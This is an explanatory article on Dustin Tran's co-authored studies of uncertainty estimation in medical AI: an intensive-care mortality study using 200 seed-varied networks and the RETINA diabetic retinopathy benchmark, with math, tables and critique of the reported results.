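# Dustin Tran's work on uncertainty benchmarks for medical imaging and health records

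## The two studies, Tran's part in them, and the ideas they use

Dustin Tran is a machine-learning researcher who co-authored two studies of uncertainty in medical prediction models. Such a model might use hospital records to estimate the probability that a patient will die in hospital, or a photograph of the retina to estimate the probability that a patient has a sight-threatening eye disease. In both studies, Tran and the co-authors tested whether a model can also give a usable signal of when its estimate is unreliable.

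The earlier study is about intensive care. In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) trained 200 near-identical neural networks on hospital records and measured how far their predictions differed for the same patient. The paper appeared at the ACM Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning in April 2020. The later study is about diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) turned two public collections of retinal photographs into the RETINA Benchmark, a reusable set of screening tasks, methods and measures. The paper appeared at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021 and was revised in 2022.

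A hospital has reason to want a measure of a model's uncertainty as well as its prediction. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of death at 30%. Any well-trained model might give about that figure for this patient, or the figure might be an accident of one training run, and a second run would have produced 60%. A doctor might reasonably act on the number in the first case and order more tests in the second, but can't tell from the number alone which case applies. Dusenberry and colleagues point out that this problem can remain even when a model has a very good overall score.

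Band and colleagues describe a clinical workflow in which software computes a diagnosis and an uncertainty score for each photograph. If the score falls below a set threshold, the diagnosis stands without further review; otherwise the photograph goes to a medical expert. The most dangerous error is a missed case of disease with a low uncertainty score, because no expert will see that photograph.

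### Tran's part

Tran is the second of eight authors on the health-records paper, where his affiliation is Google Brain, and the eighth of nine on the retinal paper, where it is Google Research. Neither paper specifies what each author did, though the retinal paper marks Neil Band and Tim Rudner as equal contributors, and the health-records paper notes that Michael Dusenberry did the work as a Google AI Resident. Only Dusenberry, Ghassen Jerfel and Tran are on both papers.

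Both studies use tools and methods introduced in papers Tran co-authored. The health-records study uses a software module called Bayesian Layers and a measure called adaptive calibration error. The retinal study uses a training technique called Flipout and a code library called Uncertainty Baselines.

This was Tran's main line of research before large language models. Tran completed a PhD at Columbia University under David Blei and Andrew Gelman, then worked at Google on probabilistic software, uncertainty and later the Gemini models. By early 2026 Tran was leading the post-training team at xAI. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark paper Tran co-wrote, lists Tran's affiliation in October 2026 as Elorian, a visual AI startup. Andrew Dai, the last author of the health-records paper, co-founded Elorian, which came out of stealth in April 2026, according to Bloomberg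 Law's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026).

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

Both studies depend on the distinction between data uncertainty and model uncertainty. Data uncertainty (also called aleatoric uncertainty) remains even if the model is right, because the inputs are noisy or incomplete. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and no model given only those records can distinguish them. Model uncertainty (also called epistemic uncertainty) is uncertainty about which model is right. It shows up when models that are equally plausible given the training data produce different predictions.

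In Dusenberry and colleagues' formulation, a network with weights $w$ takes the patient's data $x$ and outputs a probability $\lambda = f(x, w)$. The outcome $y$ behaves like the toss of a coin that lands "yes" with probability $\lambda$, and the randomness of that toss is the data uncertainty. If we are also unsure of the weights, we replace the single fixed setting with a distribution $p(w)$. Each setting gives its own $\lambda$, so the patient has a spread of probabilities, and the width of that spread is the model uncertainty.

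To get a single prediction, one averages over the weights:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w)\, dw$$

Averaging mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Separating them requires keeping the spread of the averaged values as well as their average.

Band and colleagues use a standard identity from information theory to split the total. Entropy, $\mathcal{H}$, measures how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome in bits it runs from 0, when the answer is certain, to 1, when the probability is 50%. With the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ taken over the weights,

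$$\underbrace{\mathcal{H}\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y \mid x, w)]\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{H}(p(y \mid x, w))\big]}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{I}(y; w)}_{\text{model uncertainty}}$$

The left side is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the separate predictions, and the last is the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, which is how much one would learn about the outcome by finding out which weights are right.

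In a made-up example, every model gives patient A a 50% risk, while half the models give patient B a 10% risk and the other half give 90%.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Data uncertainty | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Model uncertainty | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |

The entropy of a 10% prediction is $-0.1 \log_2 0.1 - 0.9 \log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$ bits, and a 90% prediction has the same entropy by symmetry. So each model's prediction for patient B is fairly confident, and more than half of the total uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. For patient A, the models all predict the same even chance of the outcome.

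Dusenberry and colleagues mostly measure the spread more directly, as the standard deviation of $\lambda$ or the gap between its highest and lowest values. The standard deviation is 0 for A and 40 percentage points for B, so the two approaches lead to the same conclusion here.

More training examples resembling patient B could make the models agree, but they would not help patient A, who needs a better test or a sharper photograph.

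Band and colleagues, though, decide whom to refer by ranking cases by total entropy, because either kind of doubt can lead to a wrong prediction. Patients A and B tie on that measure, and both are referred to a doctor. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, total entropy depends only on how close the averaged probability is to 50%, so even an ordinary single network can supply a referral score. Averaging several models can change that score. Any one of patient B's models would output 10% or 90%, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so B would rank as less doubtful than someone with a 20% risk (0.72 bits), but averaging the models' outputs moves B to the front of the queue.

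The mutual information measures only disagreement among the models compared. Models that have the same architecture and learned from the same patients can all agree on a wrong answer, and the computed model uncertainty will then be close to zero.

### Getting many predictions for one patient

The simplest way to get a spread is to train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of the same network that differ only in their random seed, and compare their predictions. The seed controls random details of training, such as the starting values of the weights. Nothing about the data or the design gives a reason to prefer one copy over another, so Dusenberry and colleagues treat the copies' predictions as samples from the distribution over $\lambda$. The drawbacks are that 200 copies take 200 training runs and that one has to choose the number in advance.

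A Bayesian neural network produces a spread of predictions from a single model. Each weight is a probability distribution, typically a bell curve with a mean and a width, instead of a fixed number. To predict, one draws a value for every weight, runs the network, and repeats. In principle, the right distribution is the posterior, which combines a prior guess about the weights with evidence from the training data, but computing it exactly is intractable for a neural network.

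Variational inference is the usual way round this. One picks a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and searches within it for the member closest to the posterior. In practice this means minimising

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w) \,\|\, p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\ln p(y \mid X, w)\big]$$

where $X$ and $y$ are now the training inputs and outcomes, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term penalises straying from the prior $p(w)$, and the second rewards fitting the data. Both studies mainly use a factorised $q$, which treats the weights as independent of one another. This makes the search feasible but may give a poor approximation, and Band and colleagues therefore test ensembles of Bayesian networks as well as single ones.

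Bayesian Layers, a tool Tran wrote with Dusenberry, Mark van der Wilk and Danijar Hafner in 2018, supplies network layers that represent distributions over functions. Dusenberry and colleagues used it to switch easily between an ordinary network and several Bayesian versions that put distributions in different parts of the network, so they could study which parts need them.

Flipout, from a 2018 paper by Yeming Wen, Paul Vicol, Jimmy Ba, Tran and Roger Grosse, reduces noise in training. Variational inference draws random weights at each training step. If every image in a batch shares one draw, the errors are correlated and do not average out well. Flipout gives each image its own nearly independent random change to the weights, with little overhead. Band and colleagues used it to make the training of their factorised Bayesian networks more stable.

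They also included Monte Carlo dropout, a related method that needs less computation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, and here it stays on during prediction too, so repeated runs give different answers. By contrast, the deterministic network has one fixed value per weight. The retinal study labels it MAP (for "maximum a posteriori", the single most probable setting of the weights). It can represent data uncertainty through its predicted probability, but it cannot represent model uncertainty.

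Comparisons of this sort are easy to get wrong, since one method may have had more tuning than another. Uncertainty Baselines, a 2021 library by Zachary Nado and many co-authors, with Tran as last author, addresses this with a shared code base in which every method has its own self-contained, tested pipeline. The RETINA Benchmark is part of this library. Tran had a stake in the comparison, since he was also last author of the 2020 paper by Dusenberry and others that one of the competing methods, a slimmed-down Bayesian network called Rank-1, comes from.

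### Scoring predictions and scoring doubt

Researchers usually evaluate a diagnostic model by its AUC, the area under the ROC curve. This equals the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing yields 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. When the outcome is rare, they often add AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows what fraction of the model's positive predictions are correct as it finds more of the true cases.

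AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Halve every probability and it stays exactly the same, though the numbers are now badly wrong as risks. Calibration covers that side: among all patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the outcome. To measure it, Dusenberry and colleagues sort predictions into bins and compute the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\, \big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

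where $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is the average confidence there and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share that proved correct. Bins of equal width work badly when most predictions crowd into one corner, as they do when few patients die. Adaptive calibration error, which Jeremy Nixon, Dusenberry, Linchuan Zhang, Jerfel and Tran proposed in 2019, moves the edges so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Dusenberry and colleagues report both.

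Good calibration guarantees little about any one patient. A model that gives everybody the hospital's average death rate is perfectly calibrated on that hospital's patients but is no use to a doctor. Two well-calibrated models can also give the same patient very different risks, such as 10% and 60%, because calibration requires each group's death rate to match its predicted risk but doesn't determine which patients belong in the group. This limit of calibration is central to the intensive-care study.

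A further difficulty is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Test data from the same source as the training data, called in-domain data, can make a model look safer than it is. The RETINA Benchmark includes two shifts, one in the severity of the disease and one in the country where the photographs come from. A model may well be wrong about a photograph unlike any in its training set, and that is when a doctor most needs the uncertainty score to be high.

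Band and colleagues test this through selective prediction, in which the model decides only the cases with the lowest uncertainty. They rank the test photographs by total entropy, remove the most uncertain share (the referral rate, $\tau$) as if sending them to an expert, and score the model on the rest. They repeat this for every referral rate from 0 to 100%.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 photographs (90% accuracy), and a clinic refers the 200 with the highest uncertainty scores to experts. If those 200 include 80 of the errors, the model is right on 780 of the remaining 800, or 97.5%. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, the 200 include only about 20 errors, and accuracy stays at 90%. If the model tends to be most confident where it is wrong, accuracy on the remaining photographs falls, and the experts review the wrong patients.

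## Predicting deaths in intensive care with 200 near-identical models

Dusenberry and colleagues used two public collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC-III covers 46,520 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and eICU pools records from many hospitals. The main task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. On MIMIC-III, they also predicted the patient's diagnosis at discharge, choosing from 285 categories.

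The network turns each item in a patient's record, such as a drug, a lab result or a word in a clinical note, into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. A recurrent layer reads the record in time order and updates a summary of the patient with each new entry. Another layer turns the final summary into a probability of death. Dusenberry and colleagues searched automatically for the best settings, such as the size of each layer. They then trained 200 copies with those settings on the same patients, changing only the random seed.

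### Equal scores, different predictions

On the MIMIC-III test set, the 200 copies are almost impossible to tell apart by their overall scores for predicting death:

| Measure | Average of the 200 models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.862 | 0.003 |
| AUC-PR | 0.389 | 0.006 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.016 | 0.004 |

A hospital that had trained any one of these models would have had no reason to reject it. But for some patients, the lowest and highest predictions differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

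The 57.5-point range is for the most extreme patient, and a range can only grow as one adds models. If the predictions for a patient followed a bell curve, 10 models would span about 3.1 standard deviations on average and 200 models about 5.5. A patient with a 57.5-point range across 200 models would then have a range of only about 32 points across 10, even though the underlying disagreement was the same. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, and neither does the width of the middle 95% of predictions, which some later studies use.

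The models' predictions can vary much more for one patient than for another, even when both patients have the same average predicted risk. On average, the predictions varied less for patients who survived than for those who died.

### From probabilities to decisions

Disagreement about a probability matters in practice only if it could change what a doctor does. To test whether it could, Dusenberry and colleagues turned each model $m$ into an alarm that goes off when a patient's predicted probability of death $\lambda^{(m)}$ reaches a threshold $t^{(m)}$. They set each model's threshold to catch 70% of the patients who die (a recall of 70%) with as few false alarms as possible.

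Separate thresholds make the comparison fairer. If one model's probabilities are all slightly higher than the others', its threshold will be higher too, so that difference alone won't make the models disagree.

For each patient, the share of the $M$ models that raise the alarm is

$$\phi = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big(\lambda^{(m)} \ge t^{(m)}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If $\phi$ is near 0 or 1, it makes little difference which model the hospital happened to train. Suppose instead that 120 of the 200 models raise the alarm, so $\phi = 0.6$. Two models picked at random would then disagree about this patient 48% of the time. Dusenberry and colleagues plot one patient for whom the models nearly all make the same decision and another for whom they are heavily split.

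Predicted probabilities can vary widely and still lead to the same decision. If the threshold for an alarm is 10% and the predictions run from 30% to 80%, every model triggers the alarm. Predictions between 8% and 12% are much closer together, but they can split the models evenly.

### One Bayesian network in place of 200 copies

Dusenberry and colleagues also built five Bayesian networks that need less computation than the ensemble, each with probability distributions for a different set of weights. The table compares them with the ensemble. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened, so lower is better.

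| Model | MIMIC-III test AUC-PR | MIMIC-III test NLL | eICU validation NLL | eICU test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 200 | 0.392 | 0.2051 | 0.1435 | 0.2435 |
| Bayesian embeddings | 0.398 | 0.2059 | 0.1455 | 0.1620 |
| Bayesian output layer | 0.370 | 0.2246 | 0.1664 | 0.1810 |
| Bayesian hidden and output layers | 0.389 | 0.2102 | 0.1619 | 0.1713 |
| Bayesian recurrent, hidden and output layers | 0.386 | 0.2146 | 0.1477 | 0.1583 |
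| Fully Bayesian | 0.383 | 0.2103 | 0.1377 | 0.1541 |

The version with Bayesian embeddings looks more parameter-efficient than the ensemble. It has a slightly higher AUC-PR on MIMIC-III and uses 7.22 million parameters, while each of the 200 ensemble members uses 6.16 million.

The Bayesian model's 0.006 lead in AUC-PR is too small to mean much. It is about the same as the standard deviation across ordinary copies that differ only in their random seed, and the Bayesian result comes from a single training run. The ensemble has the higher AUC on the same test set (0.864 against 0.861).

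Dusenberry and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.001 for AUC-PR and ±0.0005 for AUC, but these look far too narrow. With roughly 5,600 hospital stays in the test set, the AUC interval should be between ±0.01 and ±0.02, which is wider than the reported one by a factor of about the square root of 1,000. The reported intervals came from 1,000 resampled test sets, so a likely explanation is that they describe the precision of the average score over those sets, which is much greater than the precision of the score itself.

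It's also hard to tell from this table which part of a network should be Bayesian. The automatic search gave the last two versions much smaller networks, with 16 recurrent units and no hidden layer, while the others have 1,024 recurrent units and a hidden layer of 512. Their scores therefore reflect network size as well as which part is Bayesian.

Dusenberry and colleagues conclude that all the Bayesian versions match or beat the ensemble on log-likelihood in both datasets. This is not true of all of them on the MIMIC-III test set, where the ensemble has the best score, Bayesian embeddings come close, and the Bayesian output layer is almost 10% worse. The claim may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, in which three of the five Bayesian versions beat the ensemble on that test set and the other two were close.

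On eICU the claim depends on the ensemble's test NLL of 0.2435. Judging from the other results, this number is probably a misprint. It is exactly 0.1 higher than the ensemble's validation NLL of 0.1435, while the five Bayesian versions rise by between 0.009 and 0.017. The ensemble also has the best AUC on the eICU test set, which would be surprising if its likelihood were by far the worst. If its NLL rose by as much as the others did, it would be about 0.15 or 0.16 on the test set, level with the best Bayesian versions.

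Before replacing one approach with the other, a hospital would need to know that both are uncertain about the same patients, and similar scores wouldn't establish that. As evidence, Dusenberry and colleagues plot the two sets of predictions for four patients and judge by eye that they are in line with each other. A correlation between the two spreads across all patients would have been a much stronger test.

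### Which patients and which words

Dusenberry and colleagues next scored each of the 200 models separately on men and on women in the MIMIC-III validation set. Models that did better on men tended to do worse on women, with a correlation of -0.442 between the two AUC-PR scores. The trade-off between the oldest quarter of adults and other age groups was weaker (correlations from -0.18 to -0.37). The choice of seed can therefore favour one group over another without showing up in the overall score. These correlations don't show how large the differences between models are, and tiny differences would matter little to patients even if the correlation were strong.

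Uncertainty also rose steadily with age, whether measured by the spread of the probabilities or by the split in decisions. The death rate rose with age too, which could explain much of the pattern by itself. A network's output layer adds up evidence on the log-odds scale, and a given change in log-odds moves a probability near 0 much less than one closer to 0.5. If changing the seed typically shifts a patient's log-odds by 0.5, a 2% risk moves by about 1 percentage point and a 20% risk by about 8. Older patients, who have higher risks, would therefore show wider spreads even if changing the seed shifted their log-odds no more than it shifted younger patients'.

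Dusenberry and colleagues note that uncertainty tracks the death rate across groups. They don't report a comparison of older and younger patients with the same average predicted risk, which would show whether age makes any further difference. It could, since the models' predictions can vary by different amounts around the same average.

The Bayesian embeddings give each word in the clinical notes its own distribution, so one can rank words by the width of their distributions. "The", "and" and "of", which each occur more than 40,000 times in the training set, have the narrowest distributions. The widest belong to words such as "labwork" (272 occurrences), "colonial" (198) and "anesthesiologist" (220). Bayesian training should produce this pattern, since there is less data to narrow the distribution of a rare word. Frequency doesn't fully determine width, though, since "tracing" is about 25%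 rarer than the other words in the bottom ten but has the fifth-narrowest distribution.

Dusenberry and colleagues suggest using such rankings to decide which kinds of patients to add to the training data. I expect the ranking of words alone to be a poor guide, because a wide distribution matters only if the word affects the prediction, and "colonial" probably has little to do with whether a patient survives.

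### Patients and cameras unlike those in training

Dusenberry and colleagues divided each dataset 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets, so they used only in-domain data and didn't test the models under distribution shift. They also didn't check whether the models make more mistakes on the patients they disagree about, so the study can't show that sending those patients to a doctor would help.

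A larger Google project also studied shift later that year, and Katherine Heller and Ghassen Jerfel co-wrote both papers. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on in-domain data. They worry that these models may have learned different rules that happen to give similar results until the data change.

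In one test, they trained 10 models to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs. The models differed only in the random starting weights of the final training stage. When tested on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data, the models' AUCs varied more than on the standard test set. Smaller samples give noisier results, and there were only 287 photographs from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference remained after a statistical correction for sample size (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

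Another test used health records from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 recurrent networks, using five seeds for each of three designs, to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. They then shifted the time of day of every entry in the test records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. These changes should have little effect on a model that has learned about kidneys, but the models performed worse and their scores varied more. In two networks that differed only in their seed, the changes flipped decisions mostly at different points in the patients' records.

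So some of the networks relied more than others on hospital routine, such as when staff order tests, and the ordinary test set hadn't revealed this difference. This suggests that the disagreement Dusenberry and colleagues measured could be larger at a new hospital. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if some members of an ensemble have learned a bad rule, averaging them all may do worse than picking a member that passes a test designed for the intended use.

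### How much uncertainty a change of seed reveals

Model uncertainty also comes from the choice of training patients and the type of model, which stay fixed when only the seed changes. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the effects of seeds and training data. They retrained each model 100 times, either with a new seed on the same patients or on a new sample of patients, and measured the width of the middle 95% of predictions.

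Their abstract describes the two effects as comparable for large neural networks, but some of their own results show a big gap. They trained networks with two hidden layers on simulated data from 500 patients. For people whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, new seeds produced a width of 13.7 percentage points and new patients a width of 49.1. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, new patients produced a width of 26 points, while new seeds changed nothing because the standard fitting method has no random element.

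Miller and Blume also used real records of deaths within 30 days of a heart attack. The neural networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression, mostly for high-risk patients. Since the relevant threshold was only about 7%, much of this variation did not change the decision.

The type of model can matter just as much. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, fitted five types to the same 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. All five had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.84, but one patient's estimated risk ranged from 3% with a random forest to 37% with a neural network. The random forest and one other model were visibly miscalibrated, which explains part of the difference. The three models with an AUC of 0.84 estimated another patient's risk at 1.1%, 1.2% and 2.8%, on either side of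 the usual 2% threshold for further action.

The spread among the 200 models' predictions is therefore best read as a lower bound on model uncertainty, and a narrow spread is only weak evidence that a prediction is sound.

### Averaging the models, or abstaining when they disagree

A hospital with several models can average their predictions. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, including Jonas Kemp, who also co-wrote the 200-model paper, tested this on Stanford health records in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022). Their models ranked patients by the risk of an emergency admission within 30 days, so that a care manager could contact those at highest risk. The researchers measured how well the rankings from ten training runs agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Single neural networks scored 0.931, logistic regression 0.965, and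 averages of ten networks 0.980.

Averaging also made the makeup of the lists more consistent. The share of each sex among the top 30 patients varied by about 10 percentage points across ten single networks and by about 5 across ten averaged ones. The AUC didn't change. But a consistent average can still be wrong, and it hides which patients the models disagreed about.

The alternative is to let the models decide only when they all agree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) tried this on five kinds of medical image in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, training 50 models for each combination of dataset and network design. The share of images on which the 50 models disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound with one design. The ultrasound dataset had only 546 training images.

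They then grouped the models into ensembles of two, five or ten that abstained unless every member agreed. These ensembles were more often correct on the cases they decided, but left others undecided. The intensive-care study lacks this kind of evidence, though these results come from images and may not carry over to health records. The method also can't catch errors that all the models share, which Lockfisch and colleagues found on chest X-rays.

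### Language models that read health records

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) applied similar ideas to language models in *Uncertainty Quantification for Clinical Tasks with (Large) Language Models*, which cites the 200-model study. They translated the codes in Stanford patients' records into plain English, then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about the patients, such as whether one would stay more than seven days. They asked a model each question five times, computed the entropy of the answers, and tested whether high entropy predicted a wrong answer.

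Entropy mostly didn't predict errors when it was calculated from either model's answers alone. For GPT-4, its AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.69 across ten tasks, where 0.5 is guessing. Pooling the two models' answers gave better predictions than either model alone in nine of the ten tasks, with an AUC of 0.84 for long stays. A plausible reason is that pooled answers can show disagreement between models, while five answers from one model all come from the same weights.

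These results are now mainly of historical interest, since both models are long out of date and each group of tasks had only 100 test records. The predictions were also poor. For high potassium, the pooled answers had an AUC of 0.26, much worse than guessing, although their entropy flagged errors well (0.85).

Chen and colleagues also trained small networks on top of a model built for medical codes, and reported that ensembles of five reduced its uncertainty. They measured this with calibration error and similar scores averaged over all patients, which don't show whether a second training run would give the same patient the same answer.

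## Retinal screening when the disease is worse than in training

Band and colleagues built the RETINA Benchmark to test whether the patients a model is unsure about are also the ones it gets wrong. The intensive-care study didn't test this.

Diabetic retinopathy develops when high blood sugar damages the small blood vessels of the retina. Early treatment can prevent loss of sight, but someone has to find the disease first, and checking photographs by hand is slow. Experts grade each photograph from 0 to 4. Band and colleagues give these shares for EyePACS, the US collection they use for training:

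| Grade | Retinopathy | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 73.7% |
| 1 | Mild | 7.0% |
| 2 | Moderate | 14.8% |
| 3 | Severe | 2.4% |
| 4 | Proliferative | 2.2% |

In proliferative disease, fragile new vessels grow and can bleed into the eye. International guidelines recommend that patients with grade 2 or higher disease see an ophthalmologist, so the benchmark counts grades 2 to 4 as positive and grades 0 and 1 as negative.

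A patient with a positive diagnosis goes to an ophthalmologist. If the diagnosis is uncertain, an expert examines the photograph again. The benchmark's referral rate counts only the uncertain cases.

### What the benchmark added to earlier work

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, had already used Monte Carlo dropout to decide which EyePACS photographs to refer. With the disease threshold at grade 2, their network's AUC was 92.7% on all photographs and 95.6% after they removed the 30% with the most uncertain predictions.

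Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) turned this experiment into a benchmark in *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*. They objected that researchers were ranking Bayesian methods on small datasets with 4 to 16 inputs per example. Mean-field variational inference had ranked above dropout on those datasets, but dropout was better at choosing cases to refer from retinal photographs.

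Filos, Rudner and Yarin Gal worked on both the 2019 benchmark and its successor. For the successor, Band and colleagues used a network about ten times as large, compared more Bayesian methods, and added the test on severe disease. They also released their code and trained models so that other researchers can add a method without repeating the study's 100 days of TPU time and 20 days of GPU time.

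### Methods and protocol

Every method uses a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network with 50 layers. Besides the deterministic network and Monte Carlo dropout, Band and colleagues tested four Bayesian methods:

- Mean-field variational inference is the factorised kind, with an independent bell curve for each weight.
- Radial variational inference also gives each weight a mean and a width, but draws the values differently. With millions of independent bell curves, almost every draw lands far from the mean. The radial version picks a random direction and takes the distance from a single bell curve, which keeps draws closer to the mean and makes training less noisy.
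- Function-space variational inference compares the distribution of the network's outputs, instead of its weights, with a prior. In the benchmark, only the weights of the final layer are random.
- A rank-1 network keeps a fixed table of weights and multiplies it by two random vectors, one for the rows and one for the columns. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs 2,000 random numbers instead of a million.

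Band and colleagues also averaged three networks of each kind. The average of three deterministic networks is the deep ensemble.

EyePACS supplied 35,126 training, 10,906 validation and 42,670 test images, some with wrong labels or visual artefacts. Band and colleagues tried at least 32 hyperparameter settings (choices such as the learning rate) for each method. For their main results, they chose the setting with the best AUC on in-domain validation images, without tuning on shifted images, and retrained each model with six random seeds. They averaged five predictions per photograph from each Bayesian network, and gave positive images extra weight in training because they are rare.

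Each ensemble consists of three networks chosen at random from the same six, and the results are averages over six such ensembles. The ensembles share members, so their reported error bars are probably too narrow.

Gal, the last author, co-wrote the papers behind three of the competing methods: dropout, radial and function-space inference. One of these came first on severe disease and another came last.

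### How a clinic would use a referral curve

A referral curve plots a model's accuracy on the photographs it keeps against the referral rate $\tau$. Suppose a model gets a share $e$ of all photographs wrong. If every wrong diagnosis has a higher entropy than every correct one, accuracy after referral is

$$A(\tau) = \min\left(1, \frac{1-e}{1-\tau}\right)$$

which reaches 100% at $\tau = e$. If entropy is unrelated to errors, the curve stays flat at $1-e$.

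A clinic could choose a target accuracy and find the lowest referral rate that achieves it, or start from the number of photographs its experts can review and find the resulting accuracy. For example, dropout's accuracy on in-domain images in the severity task rises from 90.5% with no referral to 97.2% at 50% referral. A clinic that wanted 97% accuracy might have to send nearly half its photographs to experts.

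A clinic can't sort patients who haven't arrived yet, so it would have to choose an entropy threshold on past photographs and apply it to new ones. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this is the same as setting two cutoffs on the predicted probability of disease. With a threshold of 0.72 bits, for instance, the clinic would refer every patient whose predicted probability is between 20% and 80%. If the new patients differ from the old ones, the clinic may refer a very different share of them.

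### Results on severe disease

In the Severity Shift task, Band and colleagues removed grades 3 and 4 from the training data to imitate a collection with too few advanced cases to learn from. This left 33,545 training images. They tested the models on 40,727 in-domain images of grades 0 to 2 and 3,524 images of grades 3 and 4. Judging by the image counts, this severe set combines 1,581 images removed from the training data with 1,943 from the test data.

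Every image in the severe set is positive, so accuracy on it equals sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes that a model detects. The last column, calculated from the accuracies, gives the number of missed images among the 1,762 that no expert would review.

| Method | Accuracy, no referral | Accuracy, 50% referred | Misses left at 50% referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 9 |
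| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 180 |
| Deterministic | 74.4% | 93.2% | 120 |
| Mean-field | 71.5% | 86.7% | 234 |
| Function-space | 68.6% | 88.5% | 203 |
| Rank-1 | 67.5% | 82.6% | 307 |
| Radial | 52.0% | 59.3% | 717 |

Without referral, the deterministic network misses about 900 of the 3,524 images, roughly a quarter, while dropout misses about 480. That gap is around four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of random seeds. The deterministic network's accuracy rises to 81.5% if severe images guide the tuning. Its lead over the deep ensemble at 50% referral is about one standard error and may well be noise.

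The radial networks' average of 52.0% has a standard error of 9.9 points. With six seeds, this implies a standard deviation of about 24 points between networks that differ only in their seed, so some must detect far more of the severe cases than others.

### Do the models generalise well?

Band and colleagues write that models generalise well to severe cases, and note with surprise that the models' AUC improves. The deterministic network's AUC, for example, rises from 82.0% to 86.3%. But the higher figure comes from a joint test set of in-domain and severe images. The severe images alone include no negatives, so they can't have an AUC.

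The joint figure is a weighted average, so one can work out how well the network separates severe disease from eyes of grade 0 or 1. The joint set has about 6,250 moderate and 3,524 severe images, which make up 64% and 36% of its positives. If $x$ is the AUC for severe images against negative ones,

$$86.3 \approx 0.64 \times 82.0 + 0.36\,x$$

and $x$ is about 94%. The same calculation gives about 97% for dropout and 92% even for the radial networks. Advanced disease has more obvious signs than moderate disease, so the rise in AUC isn't very surprising.

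The ranking of images therefore generalises well, but the diagnoses often don't. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, but accuracy does, and the cutoff is normally a probability of 50%. The radial networks usually give a severe image a higher probability than a negative one, yet on average they put only 52% of severe images above the cutoff. A lower cutoff would catch more severe images but also cause more false alarms.

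The models may be even worse at finding moderate disease than severe disease. The deterministic network is 87.9% accurate on in-domain images and 74.4% accurate on severe ones, but only about 15% of the in-domain images are positive, so a model that called every eye healthy would score about 85% on them. If the network correctly clears 95% of negative eyes, 87.9% accuracy means it catches only about half of the moderate cases. So the missed severe cases aren't good evidence that unfamiliarity is the main problem.

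Band and colleagues also conclude that accounting for model uncertainty can improve reliability, citing dropout's advantage over the deterministic network. But the deep ensemble, which also captures model uncertainty, does no better than the deterministic network, and the other four Bayesian methods do worse. Dropout is also a better classifier in-domain (its AUC is 89.2%), so its lead could come as much from better training as from better uncertainty estimates.

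Filos and colleagues tested this more cleanly by running the same trained networks twice, once with dropout on during prediction and once with it off. Accuracy on all photographs was almost the same (84.5% with dropout on and 84.2% with it off), but after the most uncertain half were referred, accuracy on the rest was 91.3% with dropout on and 86.1% with it off. This is good evidence that dropout's uncertainty estimates are useful in themselves, at least for a small network and the usual mix of disease grades.

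### Confident misses

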